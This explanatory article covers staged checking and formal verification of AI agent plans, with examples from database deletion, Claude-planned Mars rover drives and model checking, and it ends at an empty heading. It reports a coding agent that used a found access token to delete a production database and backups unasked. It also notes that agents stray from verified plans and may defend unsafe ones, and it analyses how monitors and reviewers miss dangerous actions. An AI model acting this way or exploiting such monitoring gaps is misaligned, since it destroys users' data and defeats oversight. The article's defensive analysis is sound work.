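# Checking AI-Generated Plans in Stages Before Execution, and What Formal Verification Can Prove

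## How plans are checked in stages, and what a proof is

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions that other programs carry out, such as querying a database, sending an email or steering a rover. Many agents write down a plan before they act. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the tools available to the agent. A short program that generates such a sequence can also serve as a plan. People and programs can inspect the plan and reject it before anything happens, and the only drawback is some delay.

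Formal verification is one way to check a plan. It proves mathematically that a precisely described system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the description covers. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no method that was rigorous, worked at scale and still let agents finish their tasks. So a proof, where there is one, is usually part of a series of checks, and the others are easier to run but less exact.

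### A plan to delete old records

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear customer records older than seven years from its database. The agent drafts a plan with four steps: find the records with no activity since the cutoff date, copy them to an archive, delete them, and report the count. Before the agent deletes any live data, the plan can go through several stages of checking. Many systems have only some of these stages, but the Mars rover drives that Anthropic's AI model Claude planned in December 2025 went through all of them.

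Conversion comes first, because software can check very little about a paragraph of English. The agent rewrites its plan as a list of tool calls with named arguments, or as a small program. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, have the AI model write a graph in which each node is a stage of the procedure and each edge is a tool call. A guard on the edge, a true-or-false condition on the data collected so far, determines whether the call may go ahead. Conversion can lose the meaning of the request. If the company meant seven years since the customer's last purchase and the structured plan filters on the date someone created the record, a check that works only from the structured plan has nothing to compare it with. (Translating plans into logic carries the same risk.)

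A parser and a type checker then confirm within milliseconds that every tool exists, no argument is missing and the cutoff is a date. They reject a request to delete everything before "old", but accept a cutoff of tomorrow because it is a valid date, even though the deletion would empty the table.

Rule checks compare the structured plan with a written policy, for instance that no deletion may run without an earlier backup of the same table. He et al. give an example from airline bookings. One plan was to look up a reservation, confirm that the customer had booked within the past 24 hours, and cancel it. The policy also required checking that the customer had not already flown any of the flights. The plan omitted this step, so the verifier rejected it before any tool ran. Rule checks apply the written rules exactly but can't catch problems those rules don't cover, so a plan that deletes records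 under a court's preservation order passes if nobody wrote a rule about such records.

A simulation runs the plan on a copy of the database and counts the records affected. If the company expected to delete 4,000 old records and the simulation deletes 400,000, the plan probably uses the wrong column. A simulation can miss problems because the copy may lack linked tables or background jobs that the live system has.

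An action can be correct in form and still do harm. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent had found an access token in a file on the user's machine and sent a well-formed, authenticated request to delete a storage volume. Railway's interface executed it, as it would have for any script. Nobody had asked for a deletion; the agent had treated it as a step towards fixing something unrelated. The same request also made the backups look unavailable, a side effect that a dry run on a copy would reveal only if the copy reproduced it. Railway recovered the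 data and now delays deletions through that interface by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, a safeguard that works even when every earlier check has failed.

A reviewer, whether a person or a second AI model, can read the original request as well as the plan, and can therefore notice that "old records" never meant the records of current customers. Most of the evidence on how well reviewers do this concerns single commands in coding tools, and it comes from a vendor with a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's AI reviewer stopped 89%. The testers had nothing at stake, which probably made them careless, but their catch rate also fell from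 about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, which looks like fatigue. People seem to pay more attention to whole plans. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of individual requests, though many of those rejections may have little to do with safety.

Approval is a separate step in which a person with authority over the database accepts the remaining risk. The approval means little unless software ties it to the exact text of the plan, because an agent can revise the plan after the person approves it.

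During execution, a monitor between the agent and its tools checks each call just before it runs, with real values in place of variables. He et al. added one because the AI model that executes the plan does not always follow it. On 50 airline tasks with the AI model GPT-5.4-mini, verifying plans in advance cut rule violations only from 13 to 10. The full system, which includes the monitor, had none, but that result is almost guaranteed because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. The small gain from verification alone is more informative, because it shows that a proof about a plan does not carry over to an agent that departs from it.

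A monitor that examines one call at a time cannot make a future action happen, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "after writing a file, read it back." A check of the whole plan can reject any plan that lacks the reading step.

If a plan must pass every check, and each check judges the plan on its own, the order of the checks doesn't change which plans pass, but it greatly changes how long the checking takes. A parser takes almost no time and a careful reader takes minutes, so it makes sense to give the reader only plans that are at least well formed.

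Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a variant in which read-only tools skip the AI reviewer, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Every other action goes through a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go on to a slower review with step-by-step reasoning. Because the slow review can overrule the filter, it lowered false rejections (harmless actions blocked) from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. It also raised false acceptances (dangerous actions allowed) from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases.

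### The arithmetic of stacked checks

Suppose a plan must pass three checks before it runs, and each check misses 10% of bad plans. If the misses are independent, a bad plan passes all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Suppose that 5% of bad plans share a flaw that none of the checks can detect. This could happen if the conversion to a structured plan used the wrong date column and every check worked from that structured plan. At least 50 of every 1,000 bad plans would then get through, however well the checks handled the other 950. Each check could still miss 10% of bad plans overall, so testing the checks one at a time would give the same results as before.

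| Number of checks | Bad plans let through per 1,000, independent misses | Bad plans let through per 1,000, with a 5% shared flaw | Good plans lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 52.6 | 98 |
| 3 | 1 | 50.1 | 143 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 50.0 | 226 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 50.0 | 401 |

The last column assumes that each check also rejects 5% of good plans, again independently. Three checks then pass 0.95³, or about 86%, of the good plans and reject the other 14%. If the checks share a flaw, a third or tenth check does little except reject more good plans. These false alarms also add work for whoever handles rejections. If 1 plan in 100 is bad, then out of 10,000 plans the three checks reject about 95 bad ones and about 1,400 good ones.

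*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out the general case. Let α be the probability that a check accepts a particular bad answer. If α varies between bad answers, the share that survives k checks is the average of αᵏ, which for two or more checks is larger than the kth power of the average α. This happens because bad answers that survive early checks tend to be those that later checks are also likely to accept. In Han's worked example, half of the candidates are correct, each check misses 30% of errors on average, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 95.3% of the surviving answers are correct, compared with 99.8% if the checks were independent. If 5% of errors are undetectable, no number of checks can improve the odds that a surviving answer is correct by more than a factor of 20.

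False rejections can turn this plateau into a decline. If a smaller share of correct answers than of wrong ones almost always passes, a long enough stack of checks removes correct answers faster than wrong ones, even if the first check clearly helped.

These are calculations from a simplified theory, but there is evidence that AI reviewers do make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. By Kohli's measure, the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The 5.1% rate should not transfer directly to plans, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed. A model also counted as wrong if it differed from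 the majority of annotators, even when that majority was narrow.

Better reviewers may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate AI models, and among those from the same developer. Reading a reviewer's internal activity instead of its written verdict doesn't seem to reduce the correlation either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), that method cut how often two AI models both accepted a false claim from 13.3% to 9.1%, but the gain came from higher accuracy, and the remaining errors were at least as correlated.

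In Anthropic's study, the AI reviewer let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the human testers had stopped only 6 of those 116. Placing a tester behind the AI reviewer would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

Han advises using a different kind of check instead of adding more of the same kind. A formal proof differs from an AI review about as much as any check can.

### What a formal proof establishes

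Formal verification starts with a formal model, M, which describes the system or its surroundings mathematically, and a specification, φ, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. The verification is a proof that M satisfies φ in every case M covers, written M ⊨ φ.

For the deletion plan, M can be small. In M, a database is any finite set of records, and each record has a date of last activity and a mark showing whether it is under a legal hold. The plan deletes every record that has no hold and was last active before the cutoff. Let φ be the requirement that, whatever the database contains, every record with later activity or with a hold is still there afterwards.

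The proof takes two steps. A record that has disappeared must have matched the filter, so its last activity came before the cutoff and it had no hold. A record that φ protects fails at least one of those conditions, so it cannot have disappeared.

This argument covers every database. Testing the plan on a thousand sample databases gives evidence about only those thousand, and if none of them contains a hold, a plan that ignores holds passes every test. An attempt to prove φ for that plan fails on an eight-year-old record with a hold. However, a plan that deletes nothing satisfies φ, so someone also has to write down a requirement that the plan do its job.

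*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes an experiment that compares testing with proof. AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for every input under one gigabyte. The experimenter had a Claude agent test the code with automatically generated inputs, after removing the proofs so that they wouldn't discourage it. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the application code. Even if every run had tried a different four-byte input, the runs would have covered less than 3% of the 4.3 billion possible inputs of that length. The agent did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a theorem, and a memory error in the underlying software.

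### Three ways to get a proof

*Model checking* is an automatic search through the reachable states of a formal model. For example, a rule might forbid any deletion before the archive copy is complete. The copy is waiting, running, complete or failed, and the deletion is pending or done, so there are eight combinations. Model checkers such as SPIN and NuSMV start from the initial state and follow every permitted step, looking for a state that breaks the rule. If the plan starts the copy in the background and moves straight on, the search soon finds such a state. It then outputs the path that led there, called a counterexample, in which the copy starts, the deletion runs and the copy fails. An engineer can act on this directly. Large models are difficult to search because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, and thirty such variables make about a billion.

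Z3, a widely used automatic solver, searches for values that make a formula true. To prove a claim, a verifier gives the solver the claim's negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the claim holds in every case. Dafny, a program verifier, works this way, and He et al. use it to check plans. For each tool call, Dafny must prove that the tool's precondition (for example, that a payment is positive) holds in every state where the plan can reach that step and the step's guard is true. A plan can fail this check because it is wrong or because the solver stops without an answer. With eight retries, the AI model produced a plan that passed in 38 of 60 attempts when it had to write the whole plan at once, and in 65 of 68 when it could assemble the plan from smaller, already verified procedures.

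*Proof assistants* such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL handle claims too complicated for a fully automatic search. A person or an AI model, using as much software help as they like, produces a proof in a very small formal language. A compact program called the kernel then accepts or rejects it. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's design, explains that the reader has to trust only the kernel, not the software that found the proof. A proof written by an untrustworthy AI model can therefore be trusted if the kernel accepts it. Kernels are also small enough to rewrite from scratch, and slides from Lean's developers (Lean, 2026) list independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself.

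### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A check is sound if it never accepts something that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects something that satisfies it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a check that rejects every plan is sound and one that accepts every plan is complete. Formal verifiers generally keep soundness and give up some completeness, so if a solver runs out of time, the plan counts as unproved even if nothing is wrong with it. In terms of the table above, a sound check has a miss rate of zero, but only for plans that violate φ within M. Flaws that φ does not cover remain in the shared 5%.

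The trusted base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must be correct for the proof to hold of the real system. The best-documented example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and proved the rest. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on some processors, so users of those processors no longer need to trust the compiler. Users must still trust the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of boot code. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the formal model, and seL4's developers say the model omits some, such as timing.

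The memory error under lean-zip was also in its trusted base, in the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. A trusted base can grow without the reader noticing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a string function whose logical definition in Lean disagreed with its compiled version. That mismatch was enough to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof used an option that accepts the results of compiled code as an extra axiom, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean lists the extra axiom on request.

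For the deletion plan, the trusted base includes the description of the database, the clock, the claim that the deletion tool removes exactly the records it receives, and the assumption that the agent will run the plan that was proved. The system described by He and colleagues explicitly assumes that its tool descriptions are accurate, and it tests this assumption during the run. If a tool's result contradicts its description, the monitor aborts the run because the proofs no longer apply.

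### Rice's theorem and systems designed for proof

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, seems to rule much of this out. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, and the same idea works for deletion plans. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a plan would ever delete a protected record. Take any program Q that cannot touch the database, and any input. Now consider a plan that runs Q on that input and then deletes a protected record. The plan deletes the record exactly when Q stops, so the checker could also tell whether an arbitrary program stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

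*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI models. It argues that no general procedure can establish whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial standard of alignment, and that developers should therefore build the guarantee into the architecture, including a guarantee that the system halts. The second point matters more for plans. Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must give a final, correct answer about every possible program, and a practical gate can drop either the requirement to always give such an answer or the requirement to cover every program.

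The checker can reject any plan it cannot prove safe. This rules out the plan that runs Q first, along with some harmless plans. Or the designers can restrict what a plan may contain. A fixed list of twenty tool calls, or a graph of steps without loops, cannot contain an arbitrary program Q, provided that the tools themselves cannot run one, and every path through it ends. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends the impossibility from what programs compute to what they observably do, but agrees with earlier work that exact answers are possible for restricted systems with inputs of fixed length. A neural network of fixed size with such an input is one of these systems, so Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about it, though the number of cases may make them impractical.

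## Mars rover drives planned by Claude in December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove along the rim of Jezero Crater on Mars, following routes Claude had planned. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates the rover. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the distances as 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

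Human planners normally draw a rover's route as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover starts new instructions at each one. For these two drives, Claude chose the waypoints but did not steer the rover. Software on the rover handled obstacles between waypoints, as it does on most drives.

### Why people have to check before the drive

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the distance to Mars as 362 million kilometres, which a radio signal crosses in about 20 minutes. The delay ranges from roughly 4 to 24 minutes as the planets move, according to Buntz (2026) in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*. If someone on Earth could watch pictures from the second drive and saw the rover heading for a patch of sand, the picture would already be 20 minutes old, and an order to stop would take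 another 20 minutes to arrive. The rover took two and a half hours to drive 246 metres, so it would have gone about 65 metres further in those 40 minutes.

Operators send the rover a complete plan and see the results later, so a person can catch a mistake only before transmission. Some mistakes are permanent because nobody can go to Mars to free a stuck rover, whereas Railway could recover the database that a coding agent had deleted.

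### From orbital images to rover commands

JPL's engineers first gave Claude Code the data and experience they had gathered over years of driving the rover. The terrain data included images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and slopes from digital elevation models, which are maps of the ground's height. Claude identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a path out of ten-metre segments. It then criticised its own route and revised the waypoints. NASA's published map of the second drive marks seven waypoints, about one every 35 metres.

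Claude wrote the plan in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based language that dates from the earlier Spirit and Opportunity rover mission. Human drivers use the same language, so JPL could run its existing checks on Claude's plan.

The main automatic check was a simulation in which engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover that modelled more than 500,000 variables. JPL says the purpose was to ensure that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation was used to check the rover's projected positions and look for hazards along the route. These are different checks, since a command can be fully compatible with the flight software and still send the rover into a boulder. Neither JPL nor Anthropic explains how the variables are divided between the two.

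The figure of 500,000 measures how much detail the simulation tracks, not how many situations it covers. Each run simulates one rover on one assumed stretch of ground, and if the real ground is different, a large share of those variables can be wrong together. AIwire (2013) described Artemis, a separate simulator that researchers tested against the paths of earlier Mars rovers. Its user chooses a soil type, and the software calculates how the rover would move over it. If the user chooses the wrong soil, the prediction can be wrong even when the calculation is correct.

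Repeating the simulation with random variations covers more situations. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) ran one plan for a simulated lunar rover 200 times at varying speeds, and the rover finished within its 24-hour limit in 99.5% of the runs. That result still depends on the assumed spread of speeds. JPL and Anthropic do not give the number of runs for the Perseverance drives.

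### What the drivers could see

Engineers also reviewed the plans, and Anthropic reports that they found only minor changes necessary. In the example it describes, the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level camera images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers split that part of the route more finely than Claude had. Closer waypoints presumably left the rover less room to drift towards the sand.

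Claude could not have found this problem by reviewing its own work. Two corridors can look identical from orbit even if the ripples reach a metre further into one of them. Claude would receive the same images in both cases, so rereading its plan could not reveal which corridor the rover was about to enter. Self-review can catch mistakes about things the images show, such as a segment that clips a visible boulder field. A second AI model with the same images would have the same limitation, even if it were much more capable. The drivers didn't have to be better than Claude at reading terrain, because they had a picture that Claude didn't have. In the earlier calculation for stacked checks, they could therefore remove part of the flaw that all the other checks shared.

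The two organisations' accounts don't quite agree on this point. JPL says that the AI used "the same imagery and data" as human planners. Both accounts could be true if JPL meant the orbital data that planners use to lay out a general route. But JPL's release doesn't mention that the reviewers had extra information, which is probably the main reason the review added anything.

The order of the checks is also a little unclear. Anthropic describes the simulation first and the drivers' changes afterwards. If that was the order, the edited plan needed its own simulation, for the same reason that an approval has to apply to the final text of a plan. JPL may well do this routinely, but neither account mentions it.

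### Checks on the rover itself

Orbital images regularly miss obstacles. In 2023 Perseverance drove 759 metres to cross a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, where the straight-line route was 520 metres. NASA attributes much of the difference to detours around rocks that the orbital images had not shown.

The software that made those manoeuvres is the last check on a route. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) explains that the software scans up to 15 metres ahead, compares each wheel's path with the height of the ground, and takes account of areas human operators have marked off-limits. JPL's animation of the 10 December drive shows the software evaluating several possible paths.

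The rover also measures slip, the share of its commanded movement that doesn't happen because the wheels are spinning, by comparing how far the wheels have turned with how far its camera images show it has moved. It can halt the drive if the slip is too high. This check can fail on featureless ground. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 75-metre stretch in late 2024 that was so featureless that the image comparison failed 34 times over three drives. For the third drive, the planners relaxed the rule to require only one successful comparison every 20 metres. The ground there was firm, and the rover's design specifications indicate that it can free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress.

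These onboard checks make it hard to know how much credit Claude's route deserves. A mediocre route through scattered rocks might have succeeded too, because the rover would have steered around them. But the rover stayed very close to the planned route on 10 December, so the software apparently had little to correct that day.

### What could be proved about a route

JPL and Anthropic describe simulation and expert review, but no proof about the route. Some properties of a route can be proved, and the simplest is valid syntax. A parser can determine whether any file is valid Rover Markup Language, because validity depends only on the file's text.

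*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents ACE, a method for checking tilt and clearance that JPL designed for Perseverance's onboard planner. For each position on a possible path, ACE draws a box around all the ground that each wheel might touch and takes the highest and lowest points in that box from the terrain map. It then uses the geometry of the suspension to calculate the worst tilt, the smallest clearance under the body and the most extreme suspension angles that those wheel heights could produce. The worst cases occur at the extremes, so ACE only has to check each wheel's highest and lowest positions, which gives eight combinations for the three wheels on one side.

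Sideways tilt shows how the last step works. Suppose the left and right suspension joints are 2 metres apart. ACE calculates from the terrain map that the left joint must be between 0 and 10 centimetres above a reference level, and the right joint between 0 and 20 centimetres. The height difference is at most 20 centimetres, so the tilt is at most arcsin(0.20/2), or about 5.7 degrees. This limit holds for every position of the joints within those ranges, whereas a simulation would calculate the tilt for one position at a time.

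In the notation of the previous section, M is the terrain map together with the suspension geometry, and φ is the set of safety limits. The map's accuracy is part of the trusted base, and Otsu and colleagues tested its effect. In their simulations, where ACE had the exact terrain, the rover's true position always stayed within the calculated bounds. They then drove a test rover for 130 metres with a map built from real camera images, and the bounds held in 98.74% of samples, with errors of up to about 3 degrees. Allowing an extra 15 millimetres of error in every ground height raised this to 100%. But 15 millimetres was roughly the worst camera error in that test, so the guarantee applies on Mars only if the cameras there are at least as accurate.

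| Property of the route | What a proof could cover | What it would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The commands are valid | Every possible file | The parser implements the language correctly |
| The planned line avoids off-limits areas | The whole line | The rover's estimate of its own position is accurate |
| Tilt and clearance stay within limits | The worst case at each position checked | The terrain map is accurate to within a known margin, and the ground is firm |
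| The wheels will grip | Only a conditional claim, such as "if the soil is at least this strong" | The strength of soil that nobody has measured |

### Soft sand

A height map does not show whether a smooth slope is packed gravel or loose sand. Otsu and colleagues note that ACE may need separate allowances for wheels that slip or sink. An engineer could add soil strength to the formal model and prove that the rover can climb a given slope whenever the soil is strong enough, but someone would still have to supply the real value. (Proofs about AI systems that act in the world depend on a world model in the same way.)

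Researchers can estimate slip from past drives. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, trained an AI model on images and slip measurements from 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving. Given a patch of difficult ground and a patch of easy ground, the model ranks them correctly about 87% of the time. That would help a planner choose between routes, but it is far from a guarantee.

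Experts also misjudge soil. About a year before the drives that Claude planned, JPL's team expected a hill called Summerland Trail to be simple to cross. It was only moderately steep, and it looked like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had already driven over. Maimone and colleagues report that the soil gave the wheels very little traction and that many drives ended in faults, even after the team raised the slip limits. The rover eventually climbed the hill by a rockier route on the northern side.

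The rover Spirit was less lucky and got stuck in soft soil in 2009. On 6 April it photographed the ground ahead, including the site later named Troy. A darker layer covered the soft soil there, so the site is hard to notice in the picture, according to the caption in NASA's *Spirit's Look Ahead After Sol 1866 Drive*. The wheels began to sink on 23 April. Over the last five drives, which ended on 6 May, the rover moved only a few centimetres in total, with slip above 99%, and the team suspended driving. One of Spirit's wheels had already failed, and Physics Today's *Spirit lives on Mars* reports that another failed that November. In January 2010 NASA reclassified the rover as a "stationary research platform", according to Scientific American's *Unfree Spirit*.

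A route across Troy could have passed every check that JPL ran on Earth before Claude's drives. Orbital images would probably not have revealed the soft soil, and a simulation would have used whatever soil its operators assumed. Drivers had already missed the soft soil even with ground-level images. A slip limit would have triggered only after the wheels had started to spin.

### Two drives as evidence

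Two successful drives are very little evidence of how often such routes would fail. A planner whose routes trapped the rover half the time would still have a one in four chance of completing two drives. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 drive in 100 fails, JPL would need about 300 drives in a row without a failure, on comparable terrain. The two drives totalled 456 metres, around 1% of the 42.3 kilometres that Perseverance had covered by then. They also tested the whole process, including the drivers' edits and the onboard software, so they don't establish what would have happened if the rover had followed Claude's unedited route.

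Few details of the drives have been published. Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that using Claude would halve route-planning time, but it gives no supporting measurements, and the article promotes its own product. JPL and Anthropic do not give the total number of edits or compare Claude's route with one that a human planner drew for the same ground. Ho and colleagues, some of whom work at NASA's Ames Research Center, cited JPL's news release as their source when they mentioned the drives in November 2026. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reports that NASA was still testing an AI tool for preparing routes in August 2026.

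## Plans translated into logic and checked by machine

A proof about a rover's route depends on an assumption about soil that nobody has measured. A plan to manage a database is easier to describe, because someone can list every step and what it is supposed to change. If an AI model translates such a plan into a formal model, a model checker can automatically search it for violations of a rule. The search is reliable, so most of the doubt is about whether the translation is accurate.

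### The backup example

Suppose a company's rule is "verify the backup before deleting", and an agent proposes to back up some records, delete them, and then verify the backup. If the backup is faulty, the company finds out only after deleting the originals.

The AI model first rewrites the plan as a state-transition model. Each state records the facts that matter, and each action leads from one state to the next. The three facts that matter here all start out false, and each action makes one of them true.

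| State | Backed up | Deleted | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | no | no |
| After step 1 | yes | no | no |
| After step 2 | yes | yes | no |
| After step 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The AI model then translates the rule into linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about the order of events to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Eventually p", written F p, is true if p holds now or in some later state. "p until q", written p U q, is true if q holds at some point and p holds in every state before that. The company's rule becomes:

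(¬deleted) U verified

The model checker finds that "verified" first becomes true in the last state, then checks all the earlier states. "Deleted" is already true after step 2, so the checker rejects the plan and outputs the sequence of states as a counterexample.

Suppose the AI model had translated the rule as F verified ∧ F deleted, which means "eventually verified and eventually deleted". Both facts are true in the last state, so the plan satisfies this formula and the checker is correct to accept it.

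| Plan | (¬deleted) U verified | F verified ∧ F deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Back up, verify, delete | accepts | accepts |
| Back up, delete, verify | rejects | accepts |
| Back up | rejects | rejects |
| Verify, back up, delete | accepts | accepts |

The correct operator, "until", requires the verification to happen at some point, so the formula rejects a plan that makes a backup and deletes nothing. A variant called "weak until" would accept it. The formula accepts the plan in the last row, which verifies an older backup but not the new one. To exclude that plan, the formal model would have to define "verified" to mean that the new backup passed verification, not merely that a verification ran.

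### The PlanBench study

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems. Each problem describes a situation, the available actions, a goal and a plan in English, and the task is to say whether the plan is valid.

The researchers showed the AI model one worked example and asked it to write the input for the model checker NuSMV. Each fact became a true-or-false variable, each action's preconditions became conditions on when the variables could change, and a counter kept the actions in order. The requirement was F goal, meaning that the goal is eventually reached. NuSMV then used bounded model checking to search for a run of up to k steps that obeys the formal model but breaks the requirement. It encodes this search as one large logical formula for a solver, and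 any values that make the formula true describe a counterexample.

For comparison, the same AI models read each plan and judged it directly, without translating it into logic. The error rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that Ramani and colleagues report. Like the accuracy figures, they leave out plans that got no verdict because NuSMV could not read the AI model's file.

| AI model and method | Bad plans accepted | Good plans rejected | No verdict | Accuracy |
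|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 2.9% | 32.0% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o, formal check | 39.7% | 54.5% | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, formal check | 0.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 95.9% |

The formal step made both AI models less accurate. With GPT-4o, it scored below the roughly 56% that answering "valid" every time would have scored on the same plans. With GPT-5, it let through about as few bad plans as direct judgement did, but it took three times as long and rejected many more good ones. A gate would also have to stop any plan without a verdict, so it would have blocked about one good plan in eight.

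Ramani and colleagues still see value in the formal step, because a direct judgement comes with no formal guarantee. But the guarantee applies to the formal models that GPT-5 wrote, and they note that some of these models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent. They don't say how many, and the number can't be worked out from the accuracy figures, because a careless translation of a valid plan often still produces the verdict "valid". The study also checked only whether plans reached their goals. A plan that deleted records before verifying the backup would have passed if the goal only required both to be done.

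### AI models as judges

Direct judgement did better in that study, so plans may not need to be translated into logic. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, by Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, describes a system that skips the translation. One AI model reads a household plan, such as one for making coffee, and marks steps that are unnecessary, contradictory or missing, with a reason for each. A second model then rewrites the plan. This repeats until the first model finds no more problems, or for at most five rounds.

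The researchers tested several pairs of AI models, each with a planner and a judge, on 1,408 actions that people had annotated by hand. With DeepSeek-R1 as the planner, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest recall as a judge (the share of real errors that it found) at 90%, but a fifth of its objections were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 in both roles had the highest precision (the share of objections that were correct) at 100%, but it missed 32% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 in both roles had the best balance, with 89% recall and 99% precision. A simple rule-based checker found only 22% of the errors.

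Hariharan and colleagues also report that 96.5% of plans were fixed within three rounds. They counted a plan as fixed when the judge stopped flagging errors, which also happens when the judge misses one. The judges tended to miss connections between distant steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. A rule that a backup must be verified before a much later deletion also connects distant steps. A model checker doesn't have this weakness, because it examines every state however far apart the relevant steps are.

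An AI judge is not a sound check, because high recall on one set of household tasks doesn't show how well it will judge the next plan. Dantas and colleagues add that an AI model that writes an unsafe plan may defend it when asked to criticise it.

### LLM-Modulo

The idea of adding an external checker to get soundness is older than the PlanBench study. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loop in which an AI model suggests a plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness; one example is VAL, which checks a plan against a formal model of the domain. Soft critics judge matters such as style and can be AI models themselves. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the loop continues until every hard critic accepts the plan.

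If the hard critics are sound, the whole system is sound, however unreliable the AI model is. The model's reliability only affects how often the system finds a plan. With VAL as the critic, the system solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, and 70% of delivery problems. When the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading ones, it solved only about 10% of the block-stacking problems, but every plan it returned was correct according to VAL's formal model.

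In LLM-Modulo, an AI model may help draft the formal model of the domain, but a human expert approves it once and the system reuses it for every plan. In the PlanBench study, the AI model wrote a new formal model for each plan and nobody approved it, so each formal model could contain new errors.

Kambhampati and colleagues based their case on the weakness of AI models at the time. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, and on problems like map colouring it did worse after criticising its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct ones. That part of the argument is out of date. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged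 97% on PlanBench tasks with or without a formal planning language, though GPT-5.4 still did much better with one.

An external checker is useful even when an AI model plans well. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed to solve 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa relied on a validation program to tell which of its solutions were correct.

### How often translations are wrong

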